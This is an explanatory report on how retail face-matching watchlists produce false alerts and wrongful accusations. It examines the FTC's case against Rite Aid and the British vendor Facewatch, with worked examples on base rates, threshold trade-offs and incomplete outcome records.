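# What retail face-matching cases reveal about oversight by deployers

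## How does face matching in shops work, and where can it go wrong?

Retail face matching uses cameras and software to compare the faces of people entering a shop with a watchlist, a stored set of faces of people the retailer suspects of theft, fraud or violence. When a visitor's face closely resembles an entry, the software sends staff a match alert. Retailers use these systems to keep repeat offenders out, but in several countries staff have followed, searched, accused or ejected innocent shoppers because of an alert.

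Two organisations usually share the work. The deployer, nearly always the retailer in these cases, uses the system on people. The vendor builds and supplies the system, and sometimes also runs the watchlist. So the vendor knows the algorithm, but the deployer is the one who can find out what happened in the shop after an alert.

The best-documented cases come from four countries and differ widely in legal standing. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, brought a complaint in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which disputed the allegations but settled. In Britain, shoppers have complained of being misidentified through Facewatch, a vendor that also runs a watchlist for its retail clients. The data protection regulator investigated the company and closed the matter without enforcement. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly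 Kind, found in 2024 that the hardware chain Bunnings had breached the Privacy Act, and a tribunal ruled on that finding in February 2026. Kind later made a similar finding against the discount department store Kmart. In New Zealand, the Privacy Commissioner examined a face-matching trial by the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island and found it lawful.

These cases are also relevant to organisations that now deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps and can themselves take actions such as sending messages or blocking an account. Like the retailers, these organisations are answerable for how software that someone else built affects people.

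### One visit, step by step

The process starts with enrolment, when someone adds a person's image and details to the watchlist. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid's entries included the person's name and year of birth, if staff knew them, and a description of what the person had supposedly done. Some images were screenshots from security cameras or photos from employees' phones.

A camera then takes an image of everyone who walks in, because the software has to compare each face with the list to find a match. In the 28 Kmart stores that Kind investigated, the system captured and analysed the face of every person who entered.

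*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) explains the next steps for a technical audience. The software finds the face in the picture and aligns it. A neural network then turns the aligned face into a template, a compact string of numbers that describes it. The network is trained to give similar templates to two photos of the same person and dissimilar ones to photos of different people. The software compares the new template with each one on the watchlist and produces a confidence score for how alike the two faces are. If a score reaches a preset threshold, staff get an alert.

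The name "confidence score" is misleading, because a score of 0.9 does not mean that the visitor is 90% likely to be the person on the list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that these scores cannot be read as probabilities of a match. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others 0 to 100, and others 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given value often changes between versions of the same product.

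After an alert, an employee compares the stored image with the visitor and decides whether they are the same person. The response can range from watching the visitor to calling the police. The FTC alleged that at Rite Aid, alerts went to company phones and most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which told staff to go up to the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

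In police investigations, the software often returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, whatever their scores. If the person is not in the database, all eight are wrong, and investigators should expect that. Shop software sends an alert only when a score clears the threshold, so the alert looks much more like an identification.

### Four ways to accuse the wrong person

A wrongful accusation, meaning any treatment of an innocent person as an offender, can start at four points in this process. They are best considered separately because fixing the problem at one point often does nothing to fix the others.

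Staff may add an innocent person to the list because a guard misreads security footage or picks the wrong customer from it. When that customer returns, the software correctly matches their face to the entry and alerts staff. The alert counts as a success in any accuracy statistic, and a better algorithm would only flag the innocent customer more consistently.

The software may match a visitor who is not on the watchlist to someone who is, because the two look enough alike. This is a false alert in the strict sense, also called a false positive, and it is the only one of the four errors that tests of algorithms measure.

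Staff may then accept a wrong match, or accept a correct one but approach the wrong customer. A US police case illustrates how much people can overlook once they have a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts that police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking after a bad match, even though she was eight months pregnant and the suspect in the surveillance footage was not.

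Finally, the response may be harsher than the case warrants. Staff might search a visitor's bag in front of other customers when a weak resemblance justified only a second look, or call the police over an entry that records an old argument about a refund. A harsher response also increases the harm from the other three errors. NIST gives the example of a casino that uses face matching to spot big spenders, where a wrongly matched visitor might get free hospitality. The same technical error in a pharmacy might get the visitor thrown out.

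### Why most alerts can be wrong when errors are rare

A hypothetical shop has 10,000 visitors a day, 5 of whom are on the watchlist. Its system detects 80% of the listed visitors and raises a false alert for 1 in every 1,000 of the others.

On an average day the system gives correct alerts for 4 of the 5 listed visitors. The other 9,995 visitors produce about 10 false alerts. So staff receive around 14 alerts, of which 4 are right:

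precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 4 ÷ (4 + 10) ≈ 29%

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is the number that matters to an employee who gets an alert on a phone. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of innocent visitors pass without an alert, even though about seven in ten alerts would flag an innocent person.

The cause is the base rate, the share of visitors who are actually on the list. If 50 listed people came in each day instead of 5, the same software would give 40 correct alerts and still about 10 false ones, for a precision of 80%. With one listed visitor a day, precision would fall to about 7%. Even if the vendor's accuracy figures are correct, a deployer cannot work out the precision of its alerts from them alone. It also needs to know how often listed people visit, or it has to count how many alerts turn out to be right.

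The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, but NIST says that a high threshold gives few false alerts and many misses, while a low one does the reverse. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the shop raises its threshold so that false alerts drop to 1 in 10,000 visitors and detection drops from 80% to 60%. It now gets 3 correct alerts and about 1 false one a day, so precision rises to 75%, but it misses 2 listed visitors a day instead of 1.

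Whether that is a good trade differs for the retailer and the customer. If the system misses someone, the retailer may lose stock or, in worse cases, staff may be exposed to someone violent. False alerts harm customers, and NIST's summary of watchlist uses describes the people harmed by uneven false-alert rates as "bystanders". The deployer therefore sets the threshold but bears only part of the harm from setting it too low. That seems like a good reason to have somebody check the setting against what happens to customers, since the shop's own losses will mostly give it reason to lower the threshold.

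### What a longer watchlist does

The figure of 1 false alert per 1,000 visitors depends on the length of the list. Each visitor gets compared with every entry, and every comparison is another chance to be wrong. Let *f* be the chance that two different people's faces match by mistake in a single comparison, and *N* the number of entries. An unlisted visitor escapes an alert only if all *N* comparisons come out right, so

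chance of a false alert = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When *N* × *f* is small, this chance is roughly *N* × *f*. If *f* is one in a million and the list has 1,000 entries, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, which gives the invented shop its 10 false alerts a day. If the list grows to 10,000 entries, the chance is just under 1 in 100, and the shop gets about 100 false alerts a day with the same cameras, software and customers.

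NIST gives a similar example, in which a casino with 500 known cheats on its list, 10,000 visitors a day and an error rate of one in a million per comparison should expect 5 false alerts daily. NIST assumes that casino staff would then investigate each alert, perhaps by taking further photos or looking at the visitor's car and companions, which few shops could do at the door.

The longer list's effect on precision depends on who is added. If ten times as many entries bring ten times as many listed visitors, correct alerts rise to 40 a day and precision stays near 29%, but ten times as many innocent people set off an alert. If the new entries are people who will never come to this shop, for example because they live in another city, correct alerts stay at 4 a day and precision drops to about 4%. Sharing a watchlist widely across a chain can easily cause this drop.

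The formula is an approximation, and for some products it is wrong. It assumes that the software runs *N* separate comparisons with independent errors. NIST notes that some developers organise the search differently or adjust the scores to the list, and that with some of these algorithms the false-alert rate stays roughly constant as the list grows. Where the formula holds, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the list gets longer. NIST also reported, in an annex to its 2019 study of demographic differences, that larger databases tend to produce higher scores for wrong candidates because they contain more people who look alike. So somebody has to revisit a threshold that suited 1,000 entries when the list grows to 10,000.

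### What current tests find

Face recognition has become very accurate under good conditions. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 on NIST's test of one-to-one comparison, which has received more than 350 algorithms. One ranked just above the middle failed to link about 1.1% of genuine pairs of border photos, at a false match rate of one in a million. Grother enrolled a single 2004 portrait among photos of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. The algorithms found it from photos taken up to 17 years later, and even from one with the head turned fully sideways.

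Grother says that a search will succeed every time, given a recent leading algorithm, an image of reasonable quality, no manipulation and a stored photo that is not too old. The person must also be in the database, and almost no shoppers are. The impressive results are mostly about finding people who are in the database, but an innocent shopper's risk depends on how well the software rejects people who are not.

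**Image quality.** Poor images cause both misses and false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many misses to photography: too little light on dark skin, too much on fair skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False matches arise mainly because two people's faces are alike, and they occur even in pristine portraits, but poor images can add to them. Grother shows a face only 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score against a different person's photo, and reports that both misses and false matches increase as the head turns away from the camera. Shop cameras often film people from above as they walk past, and a watchlist image may itself be a grainy still, so a retailer can easily end up comparing two poor images.

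**Demographic group.** Groups differ much more in false matches than in misses. NIST finds that many algorithms produce more false matches among women, people of Asian and African origin, the old and the very young, with exceptions for some products. The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. At one fixed threshold, a 2023 algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. Each comparison used good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex and similar age and origin, so poor photography cannot explain the gap.

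Searches of a whole database show a similar pattern. NIST highlights one result in which the false-alert rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and another in which the rate stayed within three times that baseline. Part of such a gap comes from the make-up of the database, because most false matches occur within a group, and a group with more entries offers more chances for one. NIST's test database held about 3.4 times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, which on the simple model above would account for only a small part of a 200-fold difference. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that these variations are shrinking as the technology develops, which should reassure a retailer buying today more than one running an algorithm from several years ago.

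A group can also get more false alerts even when it makes up less of the list. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the algorithm confuses two women a hundred times as often as two men. An unlisted woman sets off a false alert in roughly 20% of searches, and an unlisted man in 0.8%. A threshold that looks acceptable on average would be intolerable for half the customers, so NIST recommends setting it by the group with the highest false-alert rate.

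It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a particular shop, because the demographic results come from visa-style and border-crossing photos. NIST says that poor image quality may widen or narrow the gaps between groups, depending on the algorithm. A separate test, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), is closer to shop conditions. It covers whether algorithms correctly identify or ignore people in video, and its listed footage includes views from elevated cameras, crowded spaces and crime scenes such as a convenience store. The developer ROC (2024) has urged NIST to make this video test part of its continuing benchmarks, arguing that algorithms are still improving most on difficult images.

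Even if public benchmarks were perfect, a retailer would still need to check its own system. In NIST's model, the number of false alerts is the product of three factors: who walks past the camera, how often the algorithm confuses each kind of person with each other kind, and who is on the list. The vendor's algorithm determines only the second. NIST advises operators to test their own systems, including by running large batches of searches offline, because a threshold that a developer calibrated on one population can produce far more false alerts on another. Such a test would not reveal that staff had enrolled an innocent person by mistake or that a guard had approached the wrong customer. To find those errors, the deployer has to track what happens after an alert.

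## Why did Rite Aid's false alerts go uncorrected?

Rite Aid used face matching in its stores from October 2012 until July 2020. Fortune (2023) reports that a Reuters investigation led the company to abandon it. Most public knowledge of how the programme ran comes from the FTC's December 2023 complaint, whose claims are allegations. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied them in the settlement order, the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The order bars the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. According to the FTC, a federal judge entered the agreed terms in February 2024. The case therefore ended without a ruling on the facts.

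When it settled, Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, and that it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began to investigate. The last claim is compatible with the FTC's allegation that Rite Aid stopped only once it learned that press coverage was imminent. Whether the number of stores was "limited" depends on the comparison. The complaint describes a subset of Rite Aid's stores, but beSpacific's *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores* quotes Reuters, which counted 200 and called the rollout one of the largest of its kind among American retailers. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations abandon algorithms, puts the number at over 200. "Pilot" is harder to accept for a programme that lasted nearly eight years, used two vendors and,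 if the FTC is right, had its own small pilot before Rite Aid expanded it.

The complaint gives only the FTC's side. The FTC chose the examples, so the watchlist entries it describes in detail are presumably among the worst. But many of the complaint's figures are counts of alerts and of what employees typed into Rite Aid's own system, and Rite Aid's short public statement does not dispute any particular figure. The counts therefore seem more reliable than the FTC's judgement that Rite Aid's precautions were unreasonable, which a court might not have accepted.

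### What Rite Aid asked before it expanded

When Rite Aid argued internally for expanding the programme after its pilot, the only risk it listed, according to the complaint, was "media attention and customer acceptance", which is a risk to the company. The FTC argued that the risks to customers were easy to foresee, because Rite Aid had told staff to call the police in response to some alerts and quickly learned that some alerts were wrong.

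The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never measured how often alerts were false in the pilot stores. The short list of risks may explain this omission. A pilot without that measurement can still show that the cameras work and that alerts reach staff. It can even look like a success, because a false alert looks the same as a correct one until someone checks it.

If the FTC's allegations are right, Rite Aid did not get information about accuracy from its vendors either. The complaint does not name the vendors, but Gizmodo Australia, relaying Reuters, identifies them as FaceFirst, whose system Rite Aid used until 2017, and DeepCam, to which it began moving in 2018. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not ask its original vendor for any information about accuracy tests. In the contract, that vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of its face recognition and disclaimed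 responsibility for any misidentification. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid again sought no test results when it changed vendors, although by then it knew or should have known that the system produced numerous false alerts. The new vendor's alerts carried a warning that they showed a "probable match" and that "discretion is advised".

These disclaimers meant that Rite Aid had no assurance from anyone that its alerts were accurate, so it could find out only by testing them itself. Software contracts often contain such disclaimers, and they do not prove that either product was inaccurate.

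Rite Aid did have rules for checking whether vendors would keep customers' data safe. Its 2016 information security policy required new technology vendors to answer written questions and hand over any security assessments, which Rite Aid's chief information security officer then had to evaluate. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid often skipped these steps too, holding the assessments by phone and leaving most of the standard questions on its own form unanswered. The complaint describes no equivalent rule for checking whether a vendor's product would misidentify customers.

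### How poor images filled the watchlist

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept watchlist entries indefinitely. The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

A longer list produces more false alerts and closer lookalikes, which people may find harder to reject. In an experiment on police line-ups, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) found in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that witnesses who saw a lookalike from a larger database were more likely to pick that innocent person and more confident in their choice. If shop staff react similarly, a drive to enrol more people also makes false alerts more convincing.

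Rite Aid knew that photo quality mattered. Its original vendor had warned that without good photos "an enrollment is not useful", and Rite Aid's own rules called for even lighting, a neutral expression, no glasses and a view of both ears. The FTC alleged that staff regularly broke these rules by enrolling people who were wearing hats or glasses or facing away from the camera, and in some instances by photographing an image on a video monitor. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports that sunglasses make database searches less accurate. One employee told the vendor that most of the enrolled images from the face-matching cameras were inadequate, because the cameras did not adjust to changing daylight and many of the incidents happened at night.

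The image rules conflicted with the training. A guard who saw a theft on a blurry camera could follow the training and enrol the suspect only by breaking the image rules. Enrolments are easy to count, and the complaint mentions nobody whose job was to reject bad ones.

The FTC alleged that the poor images made false alerts more likely, but research only partly supports this. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, blurred or shrank mugshots and searched for matches in a database of clear ones. Past a certain level of blur, wrong identifications rose dramatically. However, their test always took the most similar face as the answer, even if the resemblance was weak, whereas shop software sends an alert only when the similarity is above a threshold.

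Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, did use a threshold and got nearly the opposite result with computer-generated faces. False matches were most common when the images were close to their original high quality. They attribute this to degraded faces looking less like everyone, including strangers, so that fewer wrong pairs clear the threshold. The exceptions were low contrast and excessive brightness, which could produce many false matches. The brightness exception is relevant to Rite Aid, whose entries allegedly included overexposed images and images with glare.

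Both experiments degraded only one of the two images. Comparing two poor images, as a shop may do, seems likely to give worse results. In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021), Deng, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon found that when a face is too blurred, dark or obscured to recognise, the network gives it a template close to those of other unrecognisable faces, whoever they belong to. A single poor entry could therefore match poor images of many different customers.

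The FTC alleged that a Rite Aid executive told a vendor that an entry uploaded earlier the same day had already caused "dozens of false alerts". That entry carried an instruction to contact the police. Deng and colleagues cut errors by 58% on one benchmark by letting the software answer "unsure" when an image is too poor. A retailer could use the same kind of score to reject a bad photo when staff try to enrol it.

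### What staff knew when an alert arrived

An alert showed the employee the stored image, the live image and an instruction. According to the complaint, it generally left out the confidence score, so an alert that had barely cleared the threshold looked the same as one far above it. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false.

Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training. The FTC alleged that in nearly all cases the company neither verified nor had any record that employees received it, and that employees with no authorisation or training sometimes used the system. The training materials explained how to navigate the app and add entries but mentioned false alerts briefly or not at all. Rite Aid never taught staff how to compare two faces, which is harder than most people assume.

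As a further check, staff were supposed to call out the name on the watchlist entry before asking a customer to leave. As of July 2020, however, most entries had no name, and the FTC alleged that employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry. Even when there was a name, the check was weak because staff did not have to look at identification. An innocent customer who didn't react to a stranger's name could easily seem to be ignoring the employee.

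Employees often responded more harshly than they had been instructed to. Some entries told staff only to observe the visitor or provide customer service. The FTC alleged that between December 2019 and July 2020, employees responding to these entries recorded asking customers to leave more often than they recorded observing them. This comparison could overstate how often staff went too far, because it covers only recorded responses, and an employee may be more likely to record an ejection than a few minutes of watching. Still, Rite Aid had written evidence from its own employees that they were ejecting people they had been told only to observe or serve. The FTC alleged that the company did nothing to improve training or supervision in response.

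### The warnings in Rite Aid's own data

Some false alerts are easy to spot without asking store staff, because one person cannot be in two distant places at once. According to the complaint, one entry set off more than 900 alerts over five days in more than 130 stores, from New York and Philadelphia to Seattle and Los Angeles. The complaint also lists over 5,000 alerts between December 2019 and July 2020 in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had created the entry. In the same period, over 2,000 alerts followed a distant alert for the same entry too quickly for one person to have plausibly caused both. These counts can overlap, so adding them could count some alerts more than once.

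The FTC also described three entries in more detail:

| Where staff created the entry | Alerts up to July 2020 | Where the alerts occurred | What staff recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, May 2020 | Over 1,000 | Over 99% in or near Los Angeles | An outcome for under 3% of alerts, always "Bad Match" |
| Near Seattle, November 2019 | Hundreds | Under 10% in or near Seattle, over half in or near New York City | No outcome for most alerts; over three quarters of recorded outcomes were "Bad Match" |
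| Norfolk, Virginia, November 2019 | Hundreds | Mostly in or near Detroit, New York City and Philadelphia | No outcome for most alerts; over 100 "Bad Match" reports |

An alert far from the enrolling store can be correct, since some thieves travel and people move house. But for the Bronx alerts to be correct, somebody enrolled in New York in May would have had to move to Los Angeles and visit Rite Aid stores there more than a dozen times a day until July, apart from a few trips back. This is implausible even if some visits produced several alerts. The complaint does not describe the enrolled image, which may have been too poor to recognise and so matched other poor images, as in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Face masks, which many American shoppers had started to wear that spring, could have made this worse.

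The FTC said the Bronx entry's 1,000-odd alerts made up nearly 5% of all those the system sent in the period, which implies a little over 20,000 in total. If alerts had come at that pace from December 2019 to July 2020, there would have been somewhere between 60,000 and 110,000, and the 5,000 distant ones would be roughly 5% to 8% of them. This extrapolation is shaky because of the pandemic, but it suggests that only a small share of alerts involved impossible distances. Distance cannot identify false alerts among the rest, such as an alert in the Bronx for an entry from the Bronx.

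These entries probably went unremoved partly because each store saw so few of the alerts. The 900 alerts averaged about seven per store over the five days, and an employee in Los Angeles who dismissed one as a bad match could not have known that over a hundred other stores were getting alerts for the same face. Only someone looking at the whole chain could see the pattern, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not regularly monitor the alerts' accuracy.

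That answer is incomplete, because some of the information did reach higher levels of the company. Employees complained about false alerts from distant entries, customers complained to the company, and at least one executive had raised a bad entry with the vendor. According to the complaint, Rite Aid still kept entries active after they had produced numerous false alerts. Employees, mostly in New York, recorded that they had followed the Seattle entry's instruction by watching the customer more closely. Some employees responding to the Norfolk entry went further than instructed and barred people from stores.

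Rite Aid could have made two easy fixes without knowing anything about how the software compares faces. It could have suspended any entry that set off alerts in two distant cities within a day, or sent alerts only to stores near the one that created the entry. Limiting alerts by distance would miss a thief who steals in several cities, but a retailer could make exceptions for the few people it has reason to think travel.

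### What happened to customers

The FTC alleged that false alerts led employees to follow customers around stores, search them, accuse them of theft in front of children or colleagues, and call the police. Because these stores were pharmacies, an ejected customer could also leave without medicine.

In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false alert. Her mother told the company that she missed work because her daughter was so upset. The complaint does not specify whether the entry the girl was matched to showed a child or an adult, or what the employees saw when they compared the images. If the entry showed an adult, employees should have recognized from the girl's age alone that the match was wrong.

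In another incident, the system matched a Black woman to an entry that Rite Aid employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake, although they would normally have had both pictures on the phone. Rite Aid investigated internally, so it knew that the software could make a gross error and that staff could act on it. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid still did not change its policies to address the higher risk to customers of some races and to women.

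Several customers told Rite Aid that they thought staff had stopped them because of their race. One, a Black man, wrote that employees "should be absolutely sure" before approaching anyone.

The FTC made two claims about race in its complaint, and the evidence is stronger for the one about where Rite Aid put the cameras. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face matching were in areas where they were not. On these figures, a store in a mainly non-White area was about six times as likely to have the technology as one in a mainly White area. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid gave priority to what it called "urban" areas and to stores along public transport routes, without considering who lived there. The complaint has no figures on theft, so we can't tell from it whether losses could explain the choice. Whatever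 the reason, even if the false-alert rate had been the same for everyone, the placement would have harmed non-White customers more, because more of them walked past the cameras.

The other claim is that the software was wrong more often about some groups. In its announcement of the settlement, the FTC said that false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities. In the complaint, it was more cautious and relied on confidence scores. Alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts in mainly White areas, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. This evidence is indirect because it describes neighbourhoods rather than individual customers, and worse lighting or cameras in some stores might also lower scores.

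The evidence on sex is similar. Alerts for entries with typically feminine names were more likely to have low scores than those for entries with masculine names, but by July 2020 most entries had no name and could not be compared.

Laboratory studies of other algorithms also found unequal error rates. Cuellar and colleagues found higher error rates for women and for Black people, with Black women worst affected. With very blurred or low-resolution images, Bhatta and colleagues found a much larger gap between women and men than between Black and White people. Gizmodo Australia reports that one former or current Rite Aid employee in a Black neighbourhood of Detroit told Reuters that the system "doesn't pick up Black people well" and that two people with similar headbands could set off a match. Together, this evidence makes unequal error rates at Rite Aid likely. Nobody can say how unequal they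 were, because Rite Aid allegedly never checked accuracy for any group, and its records were too incomplete for anyone else to check afterwards.

### Why missing records hid the error rate

Rite Aid's first system could not record whether an alert was correct, and the FTC alleged that the company set up no procedure of its own for doing so. False alerts from those years therefore cannot be counted. The later system let employees "resolve" an alert by entering what had happened, for example that it was a "Bad Match" or that they had asked the customer to leave. Rite Aid's policy required employees to resolve every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left about two thirds unresolved.

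A third of the alerts may sound like plenty to work with. An invented example shows why it is not. Suppose a retailer's system sends 900 alerts, staff record an outcome for 300 of them, and they mark 90 of the 300 as bad. Nobody knows anything about the other 600. At one extreme, all 600 were correct, and at the other, all 600 were false:

lowest possible share of bad alerts = 90 ÷ 900 = 10%

highest possible share of bad alerts = (90 + 600) ÷ 900 ≈ 77%

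The retailer cannot tell where its system's error rate falls between 10% and about 77%. The width of that range equals the share of alerts with no record, here 600 out of 900, or 67 percentage points, whatever the other 300 records contain. If staff had marked only 9 alerts as wrong, the range would run from 1% to about 68%.

The estimated false-alert rate of 90 ÷ 300 = 30% is right only if the recorded alerts resemble the unrecorded ones, which is doubtful. Employees annoyed by a false alert might be more likely to report it, which would make 30% too high. Busy employees might also dismiss an obviously wrong match without recording it, which would make 30% too low. Both could happen in different stores of the same chain. Even 90,000 alerts would leave the same range of possible rates if employees recorded them in the same way.

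Even the range from 10% to 77% assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. An employee who believes a false match and ejects an innocent customer will record that they asked the person to leave, so the worst kind of error would appear in the data as a successful alert. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid employees judged matches only by their own impression and had no training in how to do so. If some of the 210 alerts not marked as bad were also false, the true share in the example could exceed 77%.

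The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid also gives no overall error rate. The FTC alleged that employees recorded thousands of false alerts in about eight months, and that thousands of alerts came from improbable places. These figures do not prove that the system was mostly wrong, though Rite Aid could not have shown that it was mostly right.

A retailer in this position could estimate its error rate without a record of every alert. It could pick 100 of the 900 alerts at random and have someone check each one properly, for example by comparing the images carefully and finding out what happened in the store. If 30 of the 100 were false, the share of false alerts among all 900 would very probably be between about 21% and 39%. This sample would give a far better estimate than 300 records that staff chose to make, provided the checkers follow up every alert in it, including the difficult ones.

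Rite Aid could also have kept complete records. About 200 stores received a little over 20,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, an average of one or two per store per day.

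## How did British shoppers come to be wrongly accused?

On paper, the British vendor Facewatch has several of the safeguards that Rite Aid allegedly lacked. It requires a signed statement before adding anyone to its watchlist, checks likely matches with a second algorithm, and limits how far from the original shop an entry can set off alerts. Shops using its system have still ejected innocent customers. In the five cases below, the companies accept that the customer had done nothing wrong, so the dispute is only about whose mistake it was. The companies have generally blamed people in the shops rather than the software.

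### How one shop's suspicion reaches other shops

According to Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, subscribing shops supply the entries on its watchlist. A shop reports an incident with a formal witness statement, which must show that an offence took place and that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person reported. The evidence can be what an employee saw or what CCTV recorded. Facewatch says it reviews every incident to make sure the report meets both requirements.

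Reasonable suspicion requires much less evidence than a conviction, and no police officer or court has to agree. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) objects that there is "no criminal threshold" for an entry. Facewatch had replied to similar criticism in 2022 that it rejects reports of mere "unwanted conduct" and needs documented evidence of a crime. Both statements can be true. An employee who signs a false report is answerable for it, but a reviewer at Facewatch cannot tell from the signature whether the customer paid. To find out, somebody would have to check the till record, which the notice does not mention.

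The entry then becomes active in other subscribers' shops nearby. According to Big Brother Watch's 2022 complaint, entries were shared within a radius of up to 8 miles in London and 46 miles in rural areas. A 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, roughly four fifths of the area of Wales. Facewatch did not dispute these distances in its reply, though they may have changed since.

Shops cannot browse each other's entries. If another shop's entry sets off an alert, staff see images of the person, the type of offence, any warning about violence and what Facewatch calls "the percentage of certainty that the images are a match". That wording encourages staff to read a similarity score as a probability, which it is not, and NIST warned about this misreading. Facewatch does not list the witness statement among the items it shares, so staff can check whether the faces match but have to take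 the accusation on trust.

Facewatch keeps entries for up to 12 months from the person's last recorded incident, or two years if an incident involved a weapon, an injury or a threat of either. It removes an incident if the authorities find that there was no crime, drop the case or acquit the person. This does little to help someone accused only by a shop, because they are never charged and so cannot be acquitted.

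Facewatch says in its notice that it sends an alert only if the similarity is at least 99% or one of its analysts considers the faces a match. It also says there that a trained employee checks all alerts, so it is unclear whether a person at Facewatch looks at every one. The shop employee then makes the final decision and can click "no match", which removes the alert from the shop's view. Facewatch keeps alerts for seven days so that its analysts can review their accuracy.

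Legal responsibility is split between retailers and Facewatch. Under British data protection law, the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is responsible for that use. Facewatch tells retailers that they are controllers when they enter and use data, while Facewatch is the controller for the services in its system. Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, told Biometric Update that "Facewatch stores and shares all the data, not the stores". Under this division, the retailer is responsible for making a false entry and Facewatch for storing and sharing it. An innocent customer who has just been told to leave cannot know which of them made the mistake.

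### Why the regulator closed the case in 2023

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated Facewatch through site visits, interviews and requests for information. In February 2022 it told Facewatch that the company had failed to balance its own and its subscribers' interests against people's rights. The letter that closed the case (ICO, 2023) listed the eight breaches the ICO had found, which concerned fairness and transparency, limits on the purpose and length of storage, the lawful basis for using the data, the stricter rules for biometric and criminal-offence data, and the rights of children. But the ICO agreed that preventing crime was a legitimate interest and that the law allows companies to use biometric data for it.

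Facewatch sent the ICO further information in March and November 2022. The ICO's *Balancing people's privacy rights with the need to prevent crime* (2023) describes some of the changes. Facewatch would concentrate on repeat offenders and significant offences, had appointed a data protection officer, and would keep vulnerable people off the list. Biometric Update lists more signs and fewer alerts among the changes. The closure letter set out changes in 12 bullet points, all redacted. The ICO (2024) later explained that Facewatch had supplied the information in confidence and that the law prohibited disclosure. Outsiders therefore cannot check Facewatch's compliance with most of its commitments.

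Big Brother Watch's *My mum is "scared to go shopping alone"* (2025) describes a 64-year-old woman's complaint that Home Bargains, a discount chain, had put her on the watchlist over paracetamol worth less than £1. She denies stealing it. Even if she did, this hardly seems a significant offence, so unless the shop had accused her of repeated thefts, the entry seems to conflict with what Facewatch told the regulator.

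The ICO closed the case without a penalty on 28 March 2023, after deciding that regulatory action was unnecessary because of the improvements. Big Brother Watch considers this far too lenient given the number of breaches, and notes that Spain's regulator fined a supermarket chain about €2.5 million for using live face recognition. The group also presents the findings as vindicating its July 2022 complaint, although the ICO had sent the findings to Facewatch five months before that complaint.

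The letter supports Facewatch's position that catching shoplifters is a legitimate reason to use the technology, but it also supports campaigners' criticism of how the company was using it in early 2022. It is weaker evidence about the system after the changes, because the ICO based its decision on information from Facewatch. According to Big Brother Watch, Facewatch nevertheless advertised that the ICO had found it "fully compliant". In May 2023 the ICO added a paragraph to its public explanation saying the decision was "not a blanket approval", and asked the company to stop using the ICO's logo.

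The ICO's list of breaches does not include accuracy, which is a separate principle in the same article of the law. This omission matters for the cases that followed. It may be because the ICO's 2022 assessment relied on documentation from Facewatch. Documents can show how long a company keeps an entry, but they rarely show whether the person in it stole anything.

### When the watchlist entry is wrong

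Byron Long, 66, bought cat treats for £7 at a B&M discount store in Cardiff on 9 April 2025. When he came back on 29 April, an employee told him in front of other customers that he was a thief and was barred. *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology* (Shipton, 2025) reports that somebody had entered him on the watchlist for stealing £75 worth of goods on the earlier visit, although CCTV footage showed him paying.

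As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly matched Long to the man in the entry. The failures were in the shop's report and in Facewatch's acceptance of it. When Long asked whether Facewatch checked allegations, the company answered that authorised users submit the data and must confirm that it is accurate. Big Brother Watch, which took up his case, argues that this contradicts Facewatch's promise to review every incident. Both statements could be true if the reviewers only check that a report describes an offence and gives grounds for suspicion, but then they would pass any false report that was properly filled in. Facewatch said it suspended the user responsible as soon as the error came to light.

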